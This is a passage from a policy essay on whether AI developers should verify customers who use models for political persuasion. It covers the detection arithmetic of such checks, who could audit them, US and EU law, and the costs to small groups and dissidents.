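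Covert operators also keep using hosted models when they have alternatives. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the Chinese contractor behind the comments about data centres used ChatGPT even to caption stock pictures of electricity markets. The police user came back for help with office paperwork after ChatGPT refused to help with the campaign. Hosted models are convenient, and commercial contractors with small budgets may not want to maintain their own.

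The rule would therefore mainly affect commercial firms that do covert work alongside ordinary marketing. It would make hiding harder for them and leave a record that investigators could use. It would do much less to constrain intelligence services, which have money, technical staff and no fear of losing an account.

Stricter checks could also make the worst operators harder to see. OpenAI learned of the campaign against Takaichi, and of the local models, only because the user was careless enough to ask ChatGPT to edit the reports. If an identity check had kept that user out, OpenAI would have had nothing to publish. A few operators would presumably have given up at the check, but this one belonged to an organisation with hundreds of staff and access to other models. Sellers can limit this loss of visibility by keeping ordinary access open and requiring checks only for bulk messages and paid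 influence work.

### Searching a million accounts

That choice also determines how many honest customers a seller bothers. In a hypothetical example, a developer has 1,000,000 accounts, 200 of which belong to covert contractors. Its check catches 80 percent of the covert accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones. That would be far better than Facebook managed with political ads.

The share of flagged accounts that are really covert is

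covert accounts caught / (covert accounts caught + honest accounts flagged)

If the developer checks every customer, it catches 160 covert contractors (80 percent of 200). It also flags 9,998 honest customers (1 percent of 999,800). Only 160 of the 10,158 flagged accounts, or 1.6 percent, belong to covert contractors. The check is accurate for any one customer, but honest customers are so numerous that even a small error rate produces thousands of false alarms.

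Suppose the developer instead checks only the 5,000 accounts that send political messages in bulk, and 150 of the covert contractors are among them.

| | Check every account | Check bulk political messaging only |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts checked | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Covert accounts caught | 160 | 120 |
| Honest accounts flagged | 9,998 | About 49 |
| Covert share of flagged accounts | 1.6% | 71% |
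| Covert accounts missed, out of 200 | 40 | 80 |

The narrower check catches 40 fewer covert contractors but flags nearly 10,000 fewer honest customers. If an investigator needs an hour for each flagged account, the broad check takes 10,158 hours, or more than five years of one person's work, while the narrow one takes about a month. Identity checks would also be cheaper. Reuters reported that a company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. At that price, checking 5,000 accounts would cost $100,000, compared with $20 million for checking every account.

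The narrow check probably looks better in this example than it would in practice. Honest campaigns resemble covert ones more closely than a student's homework does, so the false alarm rate among bulk political senders would be higher. If it were 5 percent, the developer would flag about 243 honest accounts, and only a third of all flagged accounts would be covert. The developer would also have to find the 5,000 accounts before checking them. Facebook's record suggests that software alone would do this badly, so the developer would depend partly on customers' declarations and on counts of the messages they send.

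The 50 covert contractors outside the narrow group are not necessarily the least important. Some may write only a few letters to a minister or a town council. Others may have divided a large campaign between accounts to stay out of the group. A duty to declare paid influence work at any volume would cover both, but enforcing it would depend on tips, test orders and contradictions in what customers submit.

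### Identity, principal and purpose

Sellers can enforce an identity check better than the other checks. It relies on documents that most customers have, and platforms have used it on a large scale. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers and had passed 90 percent by 2025. Meta estimated in its documents that it could introduce universal verification in any country in less than six weeks. The main benefit is that bans become harder to evade, since a firm that keeps trying to return, as the Philippine one did, would need a new identity each time. But an identity check reveals less about the purpose of a campaign than the other checks do.

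A seller cannot reliably establish who the principal is before the work starts, because a determined customer can arrange false answers. Facebook required advertisers to name the funder of a political ad, but Le Pochat and colleagues cite earlier research, which some of them worked on, showing that an inaccurate name could satisfy the requirement. Enforcement mostly comes later, when a leak, a lawsuit or a journalist reveals that the declaration was false. The risk of exposure should deter an established agency, but it will do little to deter a contractor in a country that protects the contractor's client.

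A purpose check falls between the two, and the seller can repeat it throughout the contract. Deciding whether a request is political is hard even for people. The three researchers who classified Facebook's flagged ads could not agree on 23 percent of them, mostly ones about social issues. Noticing that a request contradicts the customer's declaration should be easier.

A purpose check would still miss honest-looking text that a customer posts under invented names. To catch the quarry letters, the seller would have to ask the newspaper whether the signers of a few published letters are real people.

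### Who could audit the checks

Sellers have a reason to check less thoroughly than they claim, because each refusal loses them a customer. Meta's documents include a "playbook" for dealing with governments that were considering mandatory verification. It advised offering a voluntary scheme, asking for time to let it work, and then seeking an extension if the government made verification compulsory. A regulator would need firm deadlines and its own evidence of how thoroughly sellers check.

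Evidence prepared by the seller can mislead. In Japan, Meta learned that officials judged its progress on scams by searching its public archive of ads. Its staff worked out which words the officials used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. Carrier Management quotes documents that describe the aim as making such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta replies that the deleted ads also disappeared from its platforms, so users benefited. That is true of those ads, but officials could no longer tell from their searches how many others remained. Japan did not introduce the verification rule that Meta had feared.

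Independent researchers could audit Facebook because its ads are public. Le Pochat and colleagues could copy every active ad from the pages they followed. Bouchaud and Liénard used data that Meta had to provide under the EU's Digital Services Act. Conversations with an AI model are private, so outside researchers could study only the messages that customers publish, and usually could not tell which model wrote them.

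The main auditor would therefore have to be a regulator, or an independent assessor with legal access to the seller's records. The Federal Trade Commission's settlement with Facebook is a precedent. An assessor could draw a random sample of customer files, confirm the identities and contracts with the people named in them, and check whether the seller had followed up on contradictions. Giving these files to a government body would create risks for lawful political groups, so an assessor who reports only totals and serious breaches might be safer.

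Random samples are good for measuring false alarms but almost useless for measuring misses. In the invented example, an assessor who reads 300 of the flagged accounts would quickly see that nearly all of them are honest. But only 40 covert contractors remain among the 989,842 accounts that passed the broad check, so the assessor would have to read nearly 25,000 of those files to expect to find one.

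Test orders solve that problem, because the auditor knows in advance which customers are suspicious. An auditor could place 40 orders through invented agencies that refuse to name a client. If the seller questioned only 10 of them, the auditor would know that most customers of this kind get through, without opening any real customer's file.

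## Would such a rule be lawful, and what would it cost legitimate speakers?

In the United States, a know-your-customer rule for persuasive AI would probably survive a court challenge only if it were narrow. The government could fairly safely require people paid to influence officials to disclose whom they work for. It would have much more trouble defending a rule that made everyone who writes about politics give their name to an AI company. European law gives governments more room, but when the EU required advertising companies to question their political customers, Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising there.

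### Can the government ask who is paying?

The US First Amendment protects speech from government interference. Courts also apply it to government demands for information, since some people would rather keep quiet than give their names.

Hired lobbyists have the weakest claim to stay anonymous. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), prosecutors accused people campaigning for higher farm prices of paying others to approach members of Congress and to get letters sent to them, without registering or reporting the money. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the lobbying law then in force, but only after reading it as limited to people who take money to influence Congress through direct contact. The Court said Congress wanted to know only "who is being hired, who is putting up the money, and how much".

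The Court treated an "artificially stimulated letter campaign" as a form of direct pressure, which would help a government that wanted to check agencies that use AI to write letters to officials. Even Justice William Douglas, who thought the law dangerously vague, accepted that Congress could require disclosure of the "real principals" behind agents who claim to speak for the public. The ruling gives less support to checks on campaigns aimed at the public, because the Court had interpreted the law as not covering them.

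FARA, the U.S. law on foreign agents, covers such campaigns, but the Supreme Court settled only a small part of its constitutionality in *Meese v. Keene* (1987). Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain without the government classifying them as "political propaganda". He produced a poll in which 49 percent of respondents said that showing such films would make them less inclined to vote for a candidate. The Court upheld the use of the term because FARA did not stop anyone from showing the films and gave audiences more information. It did not rule on the registration and disclosure duties.

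The Court contrasted FARA with a scheme it had struck down in 1965, under which the Post Office held back communist literature from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. A KYC check would resemble FARA in that it would ban no message, but a seller that produced nothing until the paperwork was complete would be holding speech back, as the Post Office did. A rule would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it let customers start on a small scale while the seller checked them.

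People speaking for themselves have much stronger protection. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court struck down a law under which Ohio had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. In 2002 it struck down a village's permit requirement for door-to-door canvassers, even though the requirement applied to every kind of message. A rule that screened anyone who sent more than a certain number of messages could therefore still be struck down, even if it ignored their content. However, McIntyre was not acting for a client, so her case does little to defend a PR agency that wants to hide who its client is.

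A seller would keep its customers' names to itself, whereas Ohio required McIntyre's name on the leaflet. A later case about confidential files limits how much that difference helps. California required charities that raised money in the state to give the attorney general the names and addresses of their major donors. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down that requirement in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). The Court held that a disclosure rule must be narrowly tailored, or closely fitted to the government's aim, even if it need not be the least restrictive option. California's investigators did not rely on the lists to open cases, and could have sent a subpoena or an audit letter to any charity they suspected. It made no difference that the state did not intend to publish the names. SCOTUSblog's *Divided court invalidates California donor-disclosure rules* (2021) reports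 that Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting from the 6-3 decision, suggested the ruling could also affect campaign contributions.

This is a serious problem for any rule that makes all political customers name their funders in advance. Under a KYC rule, unlike California's, sellers would use the answers to decide whether to accept the work. But the government would still need evidence that the questions catch covert campaigns, and Facebook's record with political advertisers provides little.

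### Can it make the seller do the asking?

Maryland tried something similar after Russia's interference in the 2016 election. It required websites with at least 100,000 monthly visitors to publish who had bought each political advertisement, and to keep further records for state inspectors. Newspapers sued, and the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and four other states, ruled for them in *The Washington Post v. David McManus, Jr* (2019).

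The judges reasoned that a candidate wants to win and will put up with some paperwork, but a website mainly wants revenue. If political advertisements bring extra paperwork and legal risk, the website does better by refusing them. Google had already stopped taking them in Maryland. An AI developer would have the same incentive to refuse political customers. Even the Republican National Committee, the biggest political spender on OpenAI subscriptions, paid too little to cover many hours of a compliance lawyer's time.

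Maryland's law also poorly fit the problem it was meant to solve. Russian operatives had mostly used unpaid posts, and the state could not name one foreign-funded political advertisement on a news site. The Fourth Circuit suggested putting the duties on the buyers of advertisements instead. The equivalent for AI would be a law that required agencies to declare their clients and punished them for lying. The seller would do little more than collect the declaration.

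The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that filed a brief supporting Maryland, argued that disclosure rules for sellers of political advertising should face no stricter test than other campaign disclosure rules. The decision also has limits, because it concerned newspapers, whose editorial freedom American courts guard closely, and a KYC rule would not force a developer to publish anything. But a rule that made customers' tools harder to get would still harm their speech. The Supreme Court recognised this kind of harm in 1983, when it struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

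Judges have been hostile to recent laws on AI in elections. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two Californian ones:

- The first would have required social media platforms to remove faked posts about candidates when users reported them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). It fell because of Section 230, which shields websites from most liability for what users post. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by lawyers for one of the challengers, records that California has appealed.
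- The second let people sue over "materially deceptive" election content. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) accepted that California had a compelling reason to act. But the law penalised fakes that harmed a candidate and not those that helped one, was too vague, and did not use the least restrictive means. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) adds that the judge thought it compelled speech as well as censoring it.

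Montana faced the same difficulty a year later. Its law requires disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, reports that a federal judge barred the state from enforcing it against a former legislator and a political committee.

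All three laws regulated what people published. A KYC rule that required the same questions for every side would avoid the bias that defeated California's second law, though "influencing a public decision" would need a careful definition to avoid that law's vagueness. Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to say that it did, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI. Even if higher courts agree, a letter that a person chooses to sign and send is still that person's speech.

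Rulings on identity checks are more favourable. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court let Texas require pornography sites to verify visitors' ages, despite the burden on adults. But the Texas law keeps children from material they have no right to see, whereas everyone has a right to political argument. The decision therefore shows little more than that a state can sometimes demand proof of identity online.

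### A company's own choice

OpenAI's ban on campaigning raises no First Amendment problem, because the amendment binds the government and not private companies. A developer could adopt every question in the hypothetical scheme, including those a state could not impose. Customers who objected would have to complain to the company or go elsewhere.

The distinction blurs when officials pressure companies. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the gun-rights group pursue a claim that a New York regulator had coerced insurers and banks into dropping it because of its views. An official who privately urged AI developers to close an advocacy group's accounts could face the same claim. A published rule at least lets customers see and challenge what the government has demanded.

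### What happened when the EU required checks

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied since 10 October 2025. Sponsors must declare whether an advertisement is political, and the companies that prepare, place or publish it must ask for that declaration and keep records for seven years. Political advertisements must carry a label naming the sponsor. Companies may use personal data to target them online only if people provided the data themselves and explicitly consented. In the three months before an election or referendum, sponsors from outside the EU are largely barred from political advertising. Fines can reach 6 percent of a company's annual turnover.

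The definition of political advertising includes messages designed to influence legislation as well as votes, so it covers many charities. It might also cover some AI companies. The regulation exempts purely ancillary services that have no influence on an advertisement's content, but that exemption would more naturally cover a print shop than a model that writes the text.

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop political advertising in the EU before the rules took effect. Meta followed in July 2025 with a ban that also covers advertisements on social issues. Both complained of legal uncertainty, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. The EU had required only transparency, but the companies chose to withdraw, as the American judges had predicted.

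Campaigners can still post on Facebook and YouTube without paying. This suits a party leader with a million followers better than a new party or a local charity, which used to buy advertisements to reach people who didn't follow it. The Dutch election of 29 October 2025 was among the first national votes without paid political advertising on Meta's or Google's services, but one election cannot show how many votes, if any, the advertisements would have changed. Under the ban, Meta also still has to decide what is political, which it has done badly in the past. If it still makes mistakes, advertisers can no longer fix them by filling in a form.

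### Recording a political purpose

A KYC file might contain the entry "campaign for abortion rights, paid for by a women's health charity". The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to information that reveals a person's political opinions, as it does to information about health and religion. Companies may not process it without a specific justification, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest and includes safeguards. The GDPR protects people, not organisations, so this restriction covers the names of the charity's campaign manager and individual donors but not the charity's name alone.

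Consent is an awkward legal basis for a check, because it must be freely given, and customers have little freedom to refuse if the seller turns away everyone who does. A developer's voluntary scheme may therefore be harder to defend legally in Europe than one that a statute requires, while the reverse is true in the United States.

A statute would be subject to limits too. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which the authorities posted declarations of private interests online, including partners' names. The court held that a partner's name needed the stronger protection because it could reveal sexual orientation, and that fighting corruption did not justify posting it publicly. The GDPR also forbids companies to collect more personal data than they need, keep it longer than necessary or reuse it for an incompatible purpose. A seller could not,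 for instance, give its list of abortion campaigners to its marketing department.

### Customers who are not worth checking

Banks often respond to customer-screening rules by dropping whole groups of customers, a practice known as de-risking. In 2023, the US Treasury identified profitability as the main factor. Small money-transfer firms and charities that work in dangerous countries were among the worst affected. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad reported trouble with banking. Few of them had done anything wrong, but checking them cost banks more than they brought in.

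The same could happen with AI. A hypothetical freelance consultant writes to councils on behalf of five tenants' associations. She pays a developer $20 a month, of which $5 is profit, or $60 a year. Since she is paid to influence public decisions for others, she needs the full check. Verifying her identity costs $20, and a reviewer paid $40 an hour spends half an hour on each of her five clients, which costs another $100. The developer loses $60 on her in the first year. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 million fine for missing something would add an expected cost of $100. A large PR firm that brings in $20,000 a year in profit would be profitable enough to justify these costs, so the rule would favour large firms, the part of the influence industry that Bell Pottinger came from, over consultants like her.

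A shared verification service could reduce the burden, because the consultant would prove her identity once and reuse the result with every seller. Regulators could also promise not to fine a seller that followed the procedure but was deceived. Without such a promise, the easiest way for a seller to avoid a fine is to refuse the consultant.

### Leaks and dissidents

Identity documents attract thieves. In October 2025 the messaging platform Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' photos of government IDs through a customer-support contractor. Many of those users had submitted the photos to prove their age. Governments also leak private records. In the charity case, the trial court found that California had failed to keep the donor lists it collected confidential.

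For most customers, a leak creates a risk of fraud. The danger is worse for an exile who pays a writer to criticise her home government, because the file might contain her name, her address, her colleagues' names and a description of the campaign before it starts. The government could get the file by hacking the seller or pressuring its local office. She could avoid this by staying below the limit for unverified accounts or by running an open-weight model herself, but a covert operator could also run such a model and is more likely to have the technical staff.

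Sellers can make the files less dangerous by deleting document images after checking them and keeping only the result. They would still have to keep clients' names, because those are the point of the rule.

### How registration became a weapon

In 1950 the scholar W. E. B. Du Bois chaired the Peace Information Center, which collected more than 2.5 million American signatures on an international petition to ban nuclear weapons. Secretary of State Dean Acheson called the petition "a propaganda trick", according to the history site Bunk. FARA.us' *The 1951 Trial of the Peace Information Center and W.E.B. Du Bois* recounts that the Justice Department told the Center to register as a publicity agent for the foreign committee that had written the petition. The Center replied that it was an American organisation and answered to nobody abroad.

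The Center closed within months under the pressure, but a grand jury indicted it anyway, along with Du Bois and four others, including its stenographer. They faced up to five years in prison. At the trial in November 1951, prosecutors argued that the Center could be the foreign committee's agent without the committee knowing it. The judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence after the prosecution rested. By then much of the press had portrayed the defendants as Soviet sympathisers. According to Lapham's Quarterly's *W.E.B. Du Bois*, the State Department held Du Bois's passport from 1952 to 1958.

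The government had inferred that the Center was acting for a principal because its message matched somebody else's. An AI seller that asked only who benefits from a campaign could easily make the same mistake. A fair rule would require evidence of payment or instructions before treating anyone as an agent. Congress narrowed FARA in this direction in 1966.

Russia, by contrast, has widened its law. Its 2012 law made non-profits register as foreign agents if they received foreign money and engaged in loosely defined political activity. Later amendments added journalists and private individuals, and since 2022 the authorities have needed to show only "foreign influence", with or without money. In December 2021 Russia's Supreme Court ordered the closure of Memorial, which documented Soviet repression, for failing to label its publications. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2022 that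 the original law violated freedom of association.

In 2024, despite mass protests, Georgia's parliament passed a law requiring organisations that received more than 20 percent of their income from abroad to register as pursuing the interests of a foreign power. In 2025 it passed another, with prison terms of up to five years, which the ruling party presented as a copy of FARA. Wording similar to FARA's does little to protect critics when the government enforcing the law wants to silence them and the courts do not stop it. American campaigners may face the same risk, since a 2025 presidential memorandum directed terrorism task forces towards non-governmental organisations.

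KYC files could be more useful to such a government than a register. A register shows what an organisation has declared, but a seller's files might also show the organisation's drafts, contact lists and plans for the next month.

### What covert persuasion costs other speakers

Supporters of a rule can reply that honest speakers are already harmed by the lack of one. In the 1954 lobbying case, the U.S. Supreme Court worried that the public's voice could be "drowned out" by special interests posing as defenders of the common good. That fairly describes the net neutrality consultation, which received millions of fake comments. People whose names the vendors had stolen also appeared to support a policy they might have opposed. A town council that learns some letters about a quarry are fake may stop trusting the real ones.

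This reply is convincing for consultations, petitions and letters to officials, where the number of submissions matters and somebody has to read them. It is weaker for social media, because most of the covert campaigns OpenAI has exposed reached too few people to drown out other speakers. The harm is therefore clearest in paid attempts to influence officials directly, which is also where American law gives a government the most room to act.

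Each of the main objections calls for a different safeguard:

| Objection | Safeguard | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| People lose the right to speak anonymously | No identity check below a generous message limit | Unpaid groups that need more messages |
| Sellers collect names they never use | Ask about clients and funders only for paid influence work and very large campaigns | Disputes over what counts as influence |
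| Sellers drop political customers | A short standard procedure, and no fines for sellers that follow it | Sellers may still ban politics by choice |
| Small customers cost too much to check | Shared verification, written reasons for refusal and a quick appeal | Somebody has to pay for the service |
| Hackers steal documents | Delete images after the check | Client names stay on file |
| Officials treat critics as agents | Require evidence of payment or instructions | Principals who hide both |
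| Governments search the files | A court order for each named customer, with notice to the customer where possible | Courts that do what the government wants |

Some of these safeguards would also help covert operators. A generous limit lets them send messages without being screened, and notice of a court order gives them time to destroy records. Court orders are also slow. Starboard registered its work for Israel only days before the midterms, and a judge who took a week to approve access to a similar customer's file would have approved it after the vote.
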